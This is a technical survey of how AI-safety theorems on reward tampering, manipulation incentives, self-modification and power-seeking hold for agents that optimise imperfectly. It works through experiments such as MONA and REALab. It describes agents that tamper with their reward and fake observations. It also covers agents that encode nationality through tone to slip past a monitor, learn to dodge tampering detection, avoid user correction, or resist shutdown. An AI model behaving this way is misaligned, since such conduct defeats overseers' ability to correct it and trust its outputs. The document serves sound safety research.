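| Exactly optimal | 100% |
| ε-optimal, ε = 0.01 | at least 50% |
| ε-optimal, ε = 0.02 | anything from 0 to 100% |
| Boltzmann, temperature 0.02 | 73.1% |
| Boltzmann, temperature 0.002 | 99.995% |
| Satisficing, threshold 0.55, random choice | 50% |

With ε = 0.01 the agent may show the neutral post half the time, and with ε = 0.02 it may show that post every time. An ε-optimal agent is therefore no longer certain to manipulate the user, but this doesn't protect the user, because showing the shifting post every time is still ε-optimal.

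The definition can also fail to match what the agent does. Suppose that users with shifted opinions clicked on the neutral post slightly more often, at a rate of 0.59. An agent that always showed the neutral post would then satisfy the inequality E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U], because its clicks would rise if the user's opinions shifted, even though it never shifts them. The inequality also holds for every policy in the model that *Agent Incentives* uses to prove this criterion complete. Utility in that model is a copy of the decision, 0 or 1, and even the policy that always earns 0 satisfies the inequality. In such cases the incentive doesn't depend on optimality, but it shows only that opinions matter to the agent's utility, not that the agent will change them.

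Ties between optimal policies cause the opposite problem. If the neutral post earned 0.60 from any user, always showing it would be optimal, and the agent would gain nothing through users' opinions under that policy. The definition requires the inequality to hold for all optimal policies, so there would be no instrumental control incentive. Yet always showing the shifting post would also be optimal. A designer can rely on the absence of an incentive under every policy when it follows from a missing path in the diagram, but not when it depends only on the model's numerical values.

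The paper's remedy is to remove the path by rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions then has no effect on the agent's utility under any policy. In the example, the predicted clicks are 0.55 for the shifting post and 0.58 for the neutral one, so an optimal agent always shows the neutral post.

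An imperfect agent will still sometimes show the shifting post by mistake. With ε = 0.01 it can do so a third of the time. A Boltzmann agent does so 18% of the time at a temperature of 0.02, and about three times in ten million at 0.002. The remedy removes the reward for manipulation at any level of optimality, but it makes manipulation rare only if the agent is good enough at maximising the new reward.

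The remedy also depends on the click model. Everitt and colleagues warn that this model has to predict what the user would click if earlier posts had not changed their opinions. They suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would receive if offered on its own. If 62% of the users in the training data had already shifted their opinions, the model would predict 0.581 clicks for the shifting post. An exactly optimal agent would then always show that post, while a Boltzmann agent at temperature 0.02 would show it only 51% of the time, so a better optimiser is more sensitive to a small error of this kind.

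A missing path is also less reassuring if another part of the system adapts to the agent. *Incentives from a causal perspective* gives the example of actor-critic learning, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them. The actor's utility is the critic's score, so by the single-agent criterion it has no instrumental control incentive on the state of the environment. But the critic learns to predict the actual reward, which does depend on the state, and the actor therefore behaves as if it were trying to control the state. Something similar could happen with a recommender if its developers kept retraining the click model on users whose opinions it had already changed.

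## Theorems that remove the incentive to tamper with reward

Removing a path from a causal diagram can also stop an agent from gaining anything by interfering with its own reward. Reward tampering means changing the process that produces the reward instead of doing the task. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes it from reward gaming, where the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function without changing the process, as the boat in the racing game did. A tampering agent might alter the code that computes the reward, the feedback that trains a reward model, the observations the model uses, or the memory location that holds the reward.

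Being slightly suboptimal doesn't keep an ordinary reward maximiser from tampering. Suppose the task earns at most 10, while overwriting the reward earns 100. An ε-optimal agent with ε = 1 must then tamper at least 98.9% of the time. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that the optimal policy would also stop people from switching the agent off or ending the tampering. An agent that never discovers the opportunity won't tamper, but its return is at least 90 below the best, so it isn't ε-optimal.

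The proposals below try to ensure that tampering gains the agent nothing. For an imperfect agent, it also matters whether tampering costs anything. Call an agent indifferent if tampering leaves its expected value unchanged, and averse if tampering lowers it by some amount δ. By the ε/Δ bound, an averse agent that is ε-optimal tampers with probability at most ε/δ. An indifferent agent may tamper every time, even if it is exactly optimal. (The papers don't draw this comparison for ε-optimal, Boltzmann and satisficing agents, so the calculations about them are not from the papers.)

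### Judging the future by the present reward function

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a grid. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. The user corrects the reward function if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change it by standing on certain tiles. An optimal standard agent makes both rocks and diamonds rewarding, then collects them all.

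At time k, the standard agent maximises

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ),

where Sₜ is the state at a later time t and Θₜ is the reward function in force at that time. Schmidhuber (2007) proposed a different objective:

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ).

Under current-reward-function optimisation, the agent evaluates every future state with its present reward function, so changing that function to make rocks rewarding later no longer adds anything to the sum.

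A change to the reward function would still affect what the agent does later. If the agent takes this effect into account when it plans, it has a reason to preserve its current reward function, so that its later actions serve its current goal. In the example, it gathers rocks and avoids the user. If the agent instead plans as if it would always follow its current reward function, it has no reason to influence that function, and it lets the user correct it.

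Both results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that rewards depend on the state of the world and not on which function is in force later. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, the first assumption fails because an agent might change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. The result for the agent that anticipates changes also requires that the function carry no information about how the world works.

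For the agent that ignores changes, the diagram has no path from later reward functions to the agent's objective. As in the previous section, this holds for every policy, optimal or not. However, it shows only that the agent is indifferent to those functions.

Suppose a diamond-gathering agent can take either of two equally long routes, one of which crosses a tile that changes its reward function to favour rocks. By its current reward function, gathering diamonds is worth 10. If the agent crosses the tile, it will later gather rocks, which is worth 2 by that same function.

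| Agent | Chance of crossing if it ignores the change | Chance of crossing if it anticipates the change |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly optimal | anything from 0 to 100% | 0 |
| ε-optimal, ε = 0.1 | anything from 0 to 100% | at most 1.25% |
| Boltzmann, temperature 1 | 50% | 0.03% |
| Satisficing, threshold 9, random choice | 50% | 0 |

The agent that ignores the change calculates a value of 10 for both routes, although crossing the tile reduces the value to the designer by 8. Small differences in convenience can therefore determine which route it takes. If the route across the tile were slightly shorter and longer routes were penalized, an exactly optimal agent of this kind would always cross the tile.

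In the grid used by Everitt and colleagues, the direct route passes the user, and avoiding the user takes two extra steps. The tiles that change the reward function are out of the way. An optimal agent that ignores changes to its reward function therefore passes the user, who corrects that function, and the agent then gathers diamonds.

The other agent avoids changes to its reward function even when the function is wrong. If a correction by the user would mean 8 less reward under its present function, it avoids the user as reliably as it avoids the tile. Everitt and colleagues say that the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

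A designer could also give the agent that ignores changes to its reward function a penalty, in its present function, for crossing the tile. A standard agent could escape such a penalty by replacing its reward function, but this agent judges the future by its present function, so the penalty still counts. A penalty of 1 would make this agent averse with δ = 1, without giving it a reason to avoid the user. But the designer would have to anticipate each kind of tampering to penalise it.

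### Learning the reward, and faking the evidence

An agent can be averse to tampering and still welcome correction if it treats the user's intended reward function as a fact it doesn't know and can't change, and the user's messages as evidence about that fact. Everitt and colleagues show that, under similar assumptions, the agent's only reason to influence the messages is to make them more informative.

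Suppose the user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds, and the agent can deliver ten items, each worth 1 if it is the right kind and −1 if it is the wrong kind. An agent that learns which kind the user wants earns 10, and one that has to guess earns 0 on average. Making the user's message useless therefore lowers the agent's expected total by 10, so an agent with ε = 0.1 does this at most 1% of the time.

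This protection depends on the agent's model of how the messages relate to what the user wants. The designer has to specify that model, because the agent never observes the intended reward. A model of a rational user, for example, doesn't describe messages that the agent has corrupted. The agent might also forcefully interrogate the user to get information. Another design doesn't need such a model because it uses the reward function that the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy.

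None of this stops an agent from faking the observations its reward depends on. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. Hibbard (2012) proposed calculating the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from its raw observations. An agent that knows it has taped up a picture doesn't believe that it has found a diamond, so it gets no reward for the picture. According to Everitt and colleagues, this works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. The agent may also be mildly averse to faking observations because the pictures block its view, but this aversion disappears once it no longer needs to look.

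### Asking about an action the agent did not take

Decoupled approval changes how an agent learns, and its main theorem doesn't assume that the agent is optimal. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) considers an agent that learns from a supervisor's approval, a score that already accounts for an action's long-term consequences. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It takes one, asks the supervisor to score the other, and learns only from that score.

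The theorem assumes that tampering adds some amount c to the score, and that c doesn't depend on which action the agent asked about. If d(k) is the true approval of the queried action k, the learning update is proportional to

(d(k) + c) × ∇ log π(k),

where ∇ log π(k) is the change in the policy's parameters that makes k more likely. This term averages to zero over the policy's own choices. Since c is independent of k, its contribution also averages to zero. The expected update is therefore the same as it would be without tampering, for every policy.

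An example from the paper has an honest action with an approval of 1 and a tampering action with an approval of 0 that adds 10 to the score. If the agent chooses each half the time, a score pushes it towards the action it asked about by half the score's size:

| Action taken | Action asked about | Score received | Push towards tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 1 | −0.5 |
| Honest | Tampering | 0 | 0 |
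| Tampering | Honest | 11 | −5.5 |
| Tampering | Tampering | 10 | +5 |

The decoupled agent's average push is −0.25, away from tampering. An ordinary agent always gets feedback on the action it took, so only the first and last rows apply to it, and its average push is +2.25, towards tampering. The decoupled agent is still pushed strongly towards tampering a quarter of the time, so the theorem describes the average direction of learning, not each step.

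If the supervisor doesn't notice the tampering and gives both actions an approval of 1, the average push is zero. Individual pushes can still be as large as 5.5 in either direction, so the agent could come to tamper by chance. Uesato and colleagues accept this. They say the agent can't be expected to actively avoid tampering that the supervisor can't detect, but it is still desirable for the agent not to pursue it.

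They consider the assumption about c too strong for many real settings. It fails if an action raises only the score for that same action, which they call self-aggrandising. Suppose the tampering action adds 10 only when the agent also asks about tampering. If the agent tampers with probability p, the average push towards tampering is

p(1 − p)(10p − 1).

This is negative when p is below 10% and positive when p is above 10%, so in this case an agent that rarely tampers at first learns to tamper even less. Uesato and colleagues suggest that guarantees of this kind may be possible, but don't prove one.

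They also prove that when Q-learning estimates the value of each action in a finite environment, the differences between its estimates converge to the true differences in approval. A Boltzmann agent using these estimates would eventually tamper only as often as it would with uncorrupted feedback. A satisficing agent has no such guarantee, because corruption can raise all the estimates above its threshold.

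The proof requires the algorithm to make larger updates for actions it rarely asks about. Without this correction, the agent often asks about tampering in the same phases of training in which it often tampers, so the inflated scores become linked to tampering. In the two-action example, the corrected algorithm favoured the honest action more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs, compared with 15 runs without the correction.

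Uesato and colleagues also ran experiments in *REALab* (2020), a simulated 3D world where the distance between two blocks encodes the agent's feedback. The agent's task is to collect apples, but it can change its feedback by moving the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
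| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |
| Secure reward, with a penalty for detected tampering | 2% | 14.4 |

The agent with a secure reward could gain nothing by moving the blocks, but it still disturbed them in 6% of episodes. The best decoupled agent did so just as often, as one would expect from an indifferent agent. Adding a penalty to the secure reward made the agent averse to tampering and reduced the rate to 2%. The same penalty failed for the agent that could gain from tampering, which learned to avoid detection by moving the blocks a little at a time. The paper therefore recommends combining detection with a training method that removes the incentive.

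The results are averages over only two training runs per method. *REALab* also notes that the blocks are less involved in the agent's tasks than human feedback would be in the real world, which makes tampering less likely in the simulation.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

In those experiments, tampering fell mostly when the agents began to learn from approval one step at a time, before decoupling. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a defence against multi-step reward hacking, where an agent needs at least two steps together to obtain the undeserved reward. Under MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", each action earns its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later, and training ignores all rewards from later steps.

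The MONA theorem uses the path criterion for instrumental control incentives. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the immediate state, reward and approval, because no path leads from later states to its objective. This also holds for every policy, but it doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as misleading the overseer about the present action.

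In one MONA experiment, a language model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. An overseer checks that the tests are correct but not that they are thorough. Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 1, and the code earns 1 with easy tests and 0.6 with thorough ones. An ordinary agent gains 0.4 by writing easy tests, but a MONA agent is indifferent, so a Boltzmann MONA agent writes easy tests half the time at any temperature. If the overseer gives thorough tests an extra 0.05, the MONA agent becomes averse to easy ones, and an agent within ε = 0.01 of optimal can write them at most 20% of the time. But if thorough tests contained more mistakes and earned only 0.95, an exactly optimal MONA agent would always write easy tests, even though it gains nothing from the later reward.

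Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA gives no guarantee against multi-step hacks, even with perfect optimisation, because the agent may set one up by accident. They argue that this is much less dangerous than deliberately searching for a hack, and that strategies the overseer doesn't understand probably have extra disadvantages. If so, the agent would be averse to those strategies, but the theorem doesn't show that the disadvantages exist or how large they are.

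In the programming experiment, the ordinary agent learned to write easy tests and scored highly in training, but its code did poorly on separate, thorough tests. The MONA agent scored lower in training but better on the separate tests. Both agents tried multi-step hacks during training, but only the ordinary agent learned to use them.

In another experiment, a model summarises a loan application and then decides from the summary whether to approve it. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The applicant's finances predict the correct decision 70% of the time, but nationality predicts it every time. The ordinary agent learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries and scored higher than is possible without using nationality. The MONA agent scored about as high as is possible without using it, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its decisions.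 In one run, a mistake in the code rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, but the ordinary agent still signalled it through tone rather than mentioning it. Farquhar and colleagues think the model tended not to mention nationality even before training. Such habits could also determine what an indifferent agent does when its reward doesn't distinguish between two actions.

Approval must not depend on what actually happens later. Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made after reading each summary. The agent learned to influence that copy through the tone of the summary, and reward hacking returned.

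The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, directly involves tampering. On a small grid, the agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode after the first box goes in, but the agent can block the camera and push in a second box. Approval is the value of each position for a policy that behaves as intended. Without discounting, a step in the wrong direction reduces the total reward by 0.02, because the agent has to step back again. The MONA agent therefore has only a slight incentive to avoid detours. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, the agent did the task less reliably.

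They also prove that if approval reflects how well an expert policy would do after each action, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. The proof assumes that the agent maximises exactly, but the guarantee weakens only gradually as the agent's errors grow. By the performance-difference lemma, an agent that falls short of the maximum by at most ε at each of T steps does at most Tε worse than the expert. With 50 steps and ε = 0.01, that bound is 0.5.

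*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the original project's released data for agents with neural network policies. Ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, while MONA led to hacking in 0.0% and the intended behaviour in 99.9%. Heath then replaced the exact approval with learned models that predict whether an action will lead to intended behaviour or hacking. The best agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath attributes its failures to too little optimisation. An agent that rarely completes the task has had little chance to learn how to hack it, so the result doesn't show whether learned approval would still prevent hacking after full training.

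## Goal preservation in agents that can modify themselves

As the previous section described, an agent avoids changes to its reward function if it judges the future by its present one and anticipates what it would do after a change. Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would protect its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system still pursue it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this argument into a theorem about agents that can rewrite themselves completely. The theorem assumes perfect optimisation, and Tětek and colleagues showed that goal protection can weaken over time if an agent is slightly suboptimal.

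### A model in which every action names the next policy

In the model of Everitt and colleagues, at each step the agent chooses an action in the world and names the policy that will make the next choice. It modifies itself by naming a policy other than its current one. It can adopt any policy that has a name (the name could be a computer program), at any step and without penalty. Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1, which plays the role of reward, so with a discount factor of γ the agent's total discounted utility is at most 1/(1 − γ).

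The theorem also requires an assumption called modification independence. The agent's utility, and its beliefs about what it will observe, may depend on past actions in the world and past observations, but not on which policies it has adopted. Self-modification then matters only through the actions it leads to. The assumption fails if, for example, people can read the agent's code and respond to it. The assumption also prevents the utility function from penalizing self-modification as such. Everitt and colleagues see this as an advantage, because some modifications are useful, such as switching to a faster program that behaves the same way.

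Finally, the theorem assumes that the agent uses its current utility function and predicts what the modified agent would do. In one of the paper's examples, a chess-playing agent discovers that it can type a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. An agent that meets the assumption predicts that its successor would play worse chess, so it doesn't type the command.

Write π₁ for the original policy, π_t for the policy in force at step t, and Q for the expected discounted utility from a given point onwards, measured by the original utility function. If π₁ is exactly optimal, then after every history h that the agent reaches,

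Q(h, π_t(h)) = Q(h, π₁(h)).

In other words, the agent never does worse than if its original policy were still making the choice.

The proof goes step by step. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far but now names a successor that would act suboptimally after some possible observation. Naming π₁ instead would have brought the same utility at this step, at least as much after every observation, and more after that one. So the agent's choice of successor was itself suboptimal, which contradicts the assumption. (Tětek and colleagues say that the equality holds only with probability 1. The two versions agree if the agent considers every observation possible, as Everitt and colleagues assume.)

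Hibbard had already proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for an agent that modifies itself only if it strictly gains. The later theorem lets the agent break ties in any way, so it covers every optimal policy. However, its proof rules out a bad successor only because an optimal agent can't accept any loss.

### How a small error grows

Tětek and colleagues study an agent that is ε-optimal when measured from the start. Their Theorem 7 states that by step t its expected discounted utility from then on can have fallen below what π₁ would achieve by at most

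min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

To prove this, let δ be the agent's expected shortfall at step t. Suppose a second agent behaves identically up to step t and then switches to the better policy. By modification independence, the two have the same experiences until the switch. Measured from the start, the second agent does better by γ^(t−1) × δ, because the gain is discounted over t − 1 steps. No agent can beat an ε-optimal one by more than ε, so δ is at most ε/γ^(t−1). δ also can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), the most that any agent can earn.

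With ε = 0.01, the limits are:

| Step | Largest expected loss, γ = 0.9 | Largest expected loss, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 | 0.012 |
| 45 | 1.03 | 0.016 |
| 67 | 10 (everything) | 0.019 |
| 230 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 459 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 918 | 10 | 100 (everything) |

Better optimisation delays the decline only slightly. With γ = 0.9, each tenfold reduction in ε delays it by about 22 steps. Even an ε of one in a million allows a total loss by step 154.

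At any fixed step, the limit on how much the agent may have lost shrinks to zero with ε, and setting ε = 0 recovers the original theorem of Everitt and colleagues. But the guarantee that the agent will never deteriorate holds only when ε is exactly zero, because for every positive ε there is a step by which the agent may have lost everything.

Tětek and colleagues show that the limit is nearly exact. In their construction, an agent has two actions, with rewards 1 and 0, and a sequence of policies in which each determines the next. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the first 66 policies take the good action and all later ones take the bad action. Measured from the start, the agent loses 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or about 0.0096, in discounted reward, so it is ε-optimal. At step 45, its future is worth 0.98 less than the best attainable, against a limit of 1.03. From step 67 on, it earns no reward. The later policies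 could be as competent as the first ones but pursue a different goal.

The theorem limits only the average loss over possible histories. In the earlier example with a rare first signal, where ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the average loss at step 2 is 0.01, but the agent loses all 10 in the one run in 1,000 where the signal appears.

### What self-modification adds

Because discounting gives late rewards little weight, an ε-optimal agent can fail late even if it can't modify itself, as with the earlier policy that earned nothing after 44 steps. The paper's combined theorem (Theorem 14) states that an agent without self-modification keeps its original guarantee at every later step. That policy is a counterexample unless the theorem assumes the stricter standard, ε-optimality after every history.

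For a fixed policy, the stricter standard rules out the decline. For an agent that modifies itself, it matters which policy has to meet the standard. If the policy in force at each step is within ε of the best still attainable, the loss never exceeds ε. It isn't enough for the original policy to meet the standard. In the construction above, π₁ would be within 0.0096 of the best after any history at all, because 66 good steps would follow whenever it took over. Its successor π₂ has a shortfall of 0.0106, which is already more than ε, and each later policy is worse. A developer who tested the original policy in every possible situation, and scored it by discounted return, would therefore find nothing wrong with it. (This argument is not in the paper.)

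### Perfect optimisers with imperfect knowledge

An agent that optimises perfectly can still be suboptimal if its utility function, beliefs or discount factor is wrong. Tětek and colleagues find that the upper bound on such an agent's loss stays constant over time. The agent never modifies itself in a way that makes the future worse by its own assessment, so it remains a perfect optimiser with the same flaw.

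If its utility function is wrong by at most e at every step, its estimate of any policy's value is wrong by at most e/(1 − γ). It may overrate the policy it follows by that much and underrate the best one by as much, so it can lose up to

2e/(1 − γ).

With e = 0.01, this limit is 0.2 out of 10 when γ = 0.9, and 2 out of 100 when γ = 0.99. An agent can lose that much if it has two actions truly worth 1 and 0.98 but values both at 0.99, because it may then always take the worse one. Random errors don't help much. In a similar example where chance decides the direction of each error, the average loss is still a quarter of the limit.

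A constant loss can still be large. If the agent's beliefs about the next observation are wrong by at most 1%, the loss is at most 1.65 out of 10 when γ = 0.9, but at most 99.5 out of 100 when γ = 0.99. (These bounds are twice the quantity B from *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, because the agent can misjudge two policies in opposite directions.) One of the paper's examples shows that large losses can actually occur when γ = 0.99. In it, utility stays at 1 until the first bad observation and is 0 afterwards. One action never leads to a bad observation and the other does so 2% of the time, but the agent believes that both do so 1% of the time. It may therefore always take the risky action and lose about two-thirds of the utility it could have had.

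An impatient agent can do even worse. An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 may have to choose between a plan that gives a utility of 1 per step for seven steps and nothing afterwards, and a plan that gives nothing for seven steps and 1 per step forever after. It prefers the first plan, which it values at 5.22, to the second, which it values at 4.78. If the correct discount factor is 0.99, the first plan is worth 6.8 and the second 93.2.

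Choosing the agent's discount factor γ therefore involves a trade-off. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 delays the possible total loss in Theorem 7 from step 67 to step 918, but it also raises the limit for a 1% error in beliefs from 17% to 99.5% of the maximum. The combined theorem adds up the limits for all four kinds of error, and in some cases a designer can improve the total by adjusting γ.

In their workshop slides, Tětek and colleagues call exponential discounting "the culprit" and ask for alternatives. One option is to add up utilities over a fixed number of steps without discounting. Late losses then count in full, so an agent within ε of the best from the start also has an expected loss of at most ε from any later step. The same ε is harder to achieve, though, because an ε of 0.01 when the total utility can reach 1,000 allows an error of only one part in 100,000. Other discounting schemes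 can change an agent's ranking of plans just because time passes, which gives even a perfect optimiser a reason to modify its future self.

### Random mistakes

Theorem 7 describes the worst case, where the agent uses its whole allowance of ε in the most damaging way. Tětek and colleagues expect quite different results for agents that make random mistakes, and suggest studying such agents next. No stochastic version of their theorem seems to have appeared since. *Path Divergence Objective* (Gavenčiak, Hyland and colleagues) proposes a model of bounded rationality based partly on the effort of processing information, which might provide a starting point.

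Random mistakes could permanently break a Boltzmann agent even if they are rare. (This example and the next are not from the literature.) Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent earns 1 at every step while its policy is intact. At each step it can keep its policy, which is worth 10, or adopt a broken one that earns nothing from the next step on, which is worth 1. At temperature 1, the chance that it adopts the broken policy is about 1 in 8,100 per step. The change is permanent, so the chance that the agent is still intact after 10,000 steps is only 29%. The risk also grows with the number of options. If the agent can choose among 1,000 different broken policies, it adopts one of them with a probability of 11% at each step.

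Tětek and colleagues ask whether an agent that knew about its own bounded rationality would be more reluctant to modify itself. In this example it would be less reluctant. The value of 10 is correct only if the agent keeps its policy for ever. If the agent knows it may break itself later, keeping its policy is worth less, which makes breaking it more likely, which lowers the value further. With 1,000 broken policies, the value and the probability stop changing only when the agent has a 99.8% chance of breaking itself at the first step.

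A satisficing agent with a threshold of 8 is also at risk. It may adopt a policy that earns 1 for 16 steps and nothing afterwards, because that policy is worth 8.15. If the agent kept its original rule, it would have to find an option worth more than 8 at every step, but the rule doesn't prevent the agent from replacing it.

### How much the assumptions matter

No obvious pressure leads an agent towards a policy that fails at step 67, like the one constructed for Theorem 7, but an ε-optimal agent also has very little reason to avoid such a policy. If the agent plans only 66 steps ahead, for example, it rates the policy exactly as highly as one that never fails. The theorem shows how much can go wrong but doesn't give the probability that it will.

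Tětek and colleagues also assume that the agent can adopt any named policy at any time, which no real system can do. They point out that worst-case results for such an agent also hold for agents with less power to modify themselves. The limit on the loss does hold for these weaker agents, but an agent with few modifications available may never get close to it, because its options may not include the harmful policies.

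The model also leaves out people who could correct the agent, which may be its most important omission. The second part of Theorem 7 suggests that they could do so with little loss of value. If the original policy is ε-optimal after every history, restoring it at any time reduces value by at most ε, and may recover nearly everything the agent has lost. Developers who kept a copy of the original could restore it regularly, without first having to detect a problem.

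People can correct the agent only if its current version lets them. The perfect agent would resist correction, like the agent in the previous section that avoided the user. Everitt and colleagues add that it might modify itself to stop learning if learning would change its goals, or to stop exploring if exploring would lower its expected utility. An ε-optimal agent has a weaker reason to resist than a perfect one when correction would lower its expected utility only slightly, but a successor with a different goal could have a strong reason to prevent people from restoring the original.

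*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) tries to solve this by changing the goal. It shows how to convert any goal that places no value on its own survival into one that leads the agent to accept updates, and proves that, under certain conditions, this doesn't reduce the agent's performance. The performance theorem concerns optimal policies, so before relying on the converted goal for an imperfect agent, one would still have to check how strongly that goal favours accepting an update. Correction could also fail even if the agent doesn't resist it. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that self-modification in pursuit of utility can lead an agent to treat evidence against its predictions as noise. Such an agent could pass familiar tests while no longer learning from human feedback.

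Developers have begun to build systems that revise their own prompts, tools and code, though these systems are not the discounted utility maximisers in the theorems. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on a system in which one agent rewrites both another agent and its own method of making improvements. Some tasks in a contaminated benchmark used self-signed security certificates, and the system added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark. The original fault came from bad evidence rather than discounting, but as in the Boltzmann example, one bad modification persisted because nothing in the process reversed it.

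*SAHOO* (2026) proposes monitoring such changes directly by combining several measures of how far a system has drifted, and penalising constraint violations as the system improves. This could detect a decline that would not show up in discounted return, provided the system cannot control the measures.

*Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (2025) offers a heuristic model of a system that improves itself using an internal score. As the system learns to exploit the score, the score matches an external measure of performance less closely, and the system needs a closer match to keep improving when its updates are larger or noisier. In this model, developers have to renew the score periodically, for example with new human data. The model bears on the reassuring result for perfect optimisers with a wrong utility function. That result's limit of 2e/(1 − γ) stays constant only because e bounds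 the error after every history, including those the agent reaches by exploiting the error.

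## Power-seeking results that do not assume optimality

Protecting its goals, staying switched on and keeping its options open would help an agent achieve almost any goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a theorem about the last two. They define the power of a state as the best return an agent could get from there, averaged over many reward functions and adjusted for discounting. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state where it can choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers. Suppose one action leads to a set of futures that includes a copy of everything another action offers. Under certain conditions, for any reward function, at least as many ways of reassigning its rewards to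 states favour the first action as favour the second. Shutdown usually leaves the agent in a single state for ever, so in many environments most reward functions have an optimal policy that avoids it.

Turner and colleagues' definition of power also assumes optimality, and they show with an example that this matters. An agent goes left or right, and then chooses among an astronomical number of actions. On the left, half of these actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right there are three final states, but only one action leads to the first, only one leads to the second, and all the others lead to the third. With random rewards between 0 and 1, an optimal agent has a power of 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the left. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so its power on the right is only 1/2, and it should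 go left to keep its options open.

### Replacing optimality with retargetability

Turner and colleagues acknowledged that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal but expected their main conclusions to generalise. Turner and Tadepalli generalised them by asking what happens when an agent's goal changes while its way of making decisions stays the same.

The main example is a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man with three final outcomes, in which the player dies at once, survives and eats a cherry, or survives and eats an apple. Set A contains only death, and set B contains the other two outcomes. A decision rule takes a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and returns the probability that the agent brings about each outcome. The rule favours B under a given utility function if it is more likely to pick an outcome in B than one in A.

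The orbit of a utility function is the set of all functions made by reassigning its numbers to the outcomes. If three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, the orbit has six members, one for each order. A decision rule is retargetable from A to B if a single permutation (a fixed way of reassigning the numbers) turns every utility function under which the rule favours A into one under which it favours B.

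Turner and Tadepalli write that B beats A for "most" utility functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour B as favour A. This follows from retargetability because the permutation turns each orbit member that favours A into a member of the same orbit that favours B. Undoing the permutation recovers the original member, so no two members are turned into the same one, and at least as many members favour B as favour A.

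A stronger version uses n permutations. If each turns every A-favouring member into a B-favouring one, and no two results coincide, then at least n times as many members favour B as favour A. In the Pac-Man example, one permutation swaps the utilities of death and the cherry, and another swaps those of death and the apple. With utilities written in the order death, cherry, apple, the swaps turn (10, 5, 0) into (5, 10, 0) and (0, 5, 10), and (10, 0, 5) into (0, 10, 5) and (5, 0, 10). The four results are all different, so n = 2.

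### The three outcomes in all six orders

The table gives the probability that Pac-Man survives under three decision rules.

| Utility of death, cherry, apple | Optimal | Boltzmann, temperature 1 | Satisficing, threshold 3, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 0 | 0.7% | 50% |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0 | 0.7% | 50% |
| 5, 10, 0 | 100% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 5, 0, 10 | 100% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 0, 10, 5 | 100% | 99.995% | 100% |
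| 0, 5, 10 | 100% | 99.995% | 100% |

The optimal and Boltzmann agents favour survival in four orders and death in two. The satisficing agent favours survival in two orders and is tied in the other four. It never favours death, so it still meets the condition for n = 2, since two is at least twice zero. These counts match those in Turner and Tadepalli's appendix. According to the table's caption, two-thirds of the orders strictly favour survival for every agent in the table, but the share for the satisficing agent is only one-third.

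Turner and Tadepalli prove the general result for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. Such a rule distinguishes outcomes only by their utilities, so swapping the utilities of two outcomes also swaps their probabilities of being chosen. The result covers maximisers, Boltzmann agents, satisficers that choose at random, and quantilizers whose base distribution is uniform.

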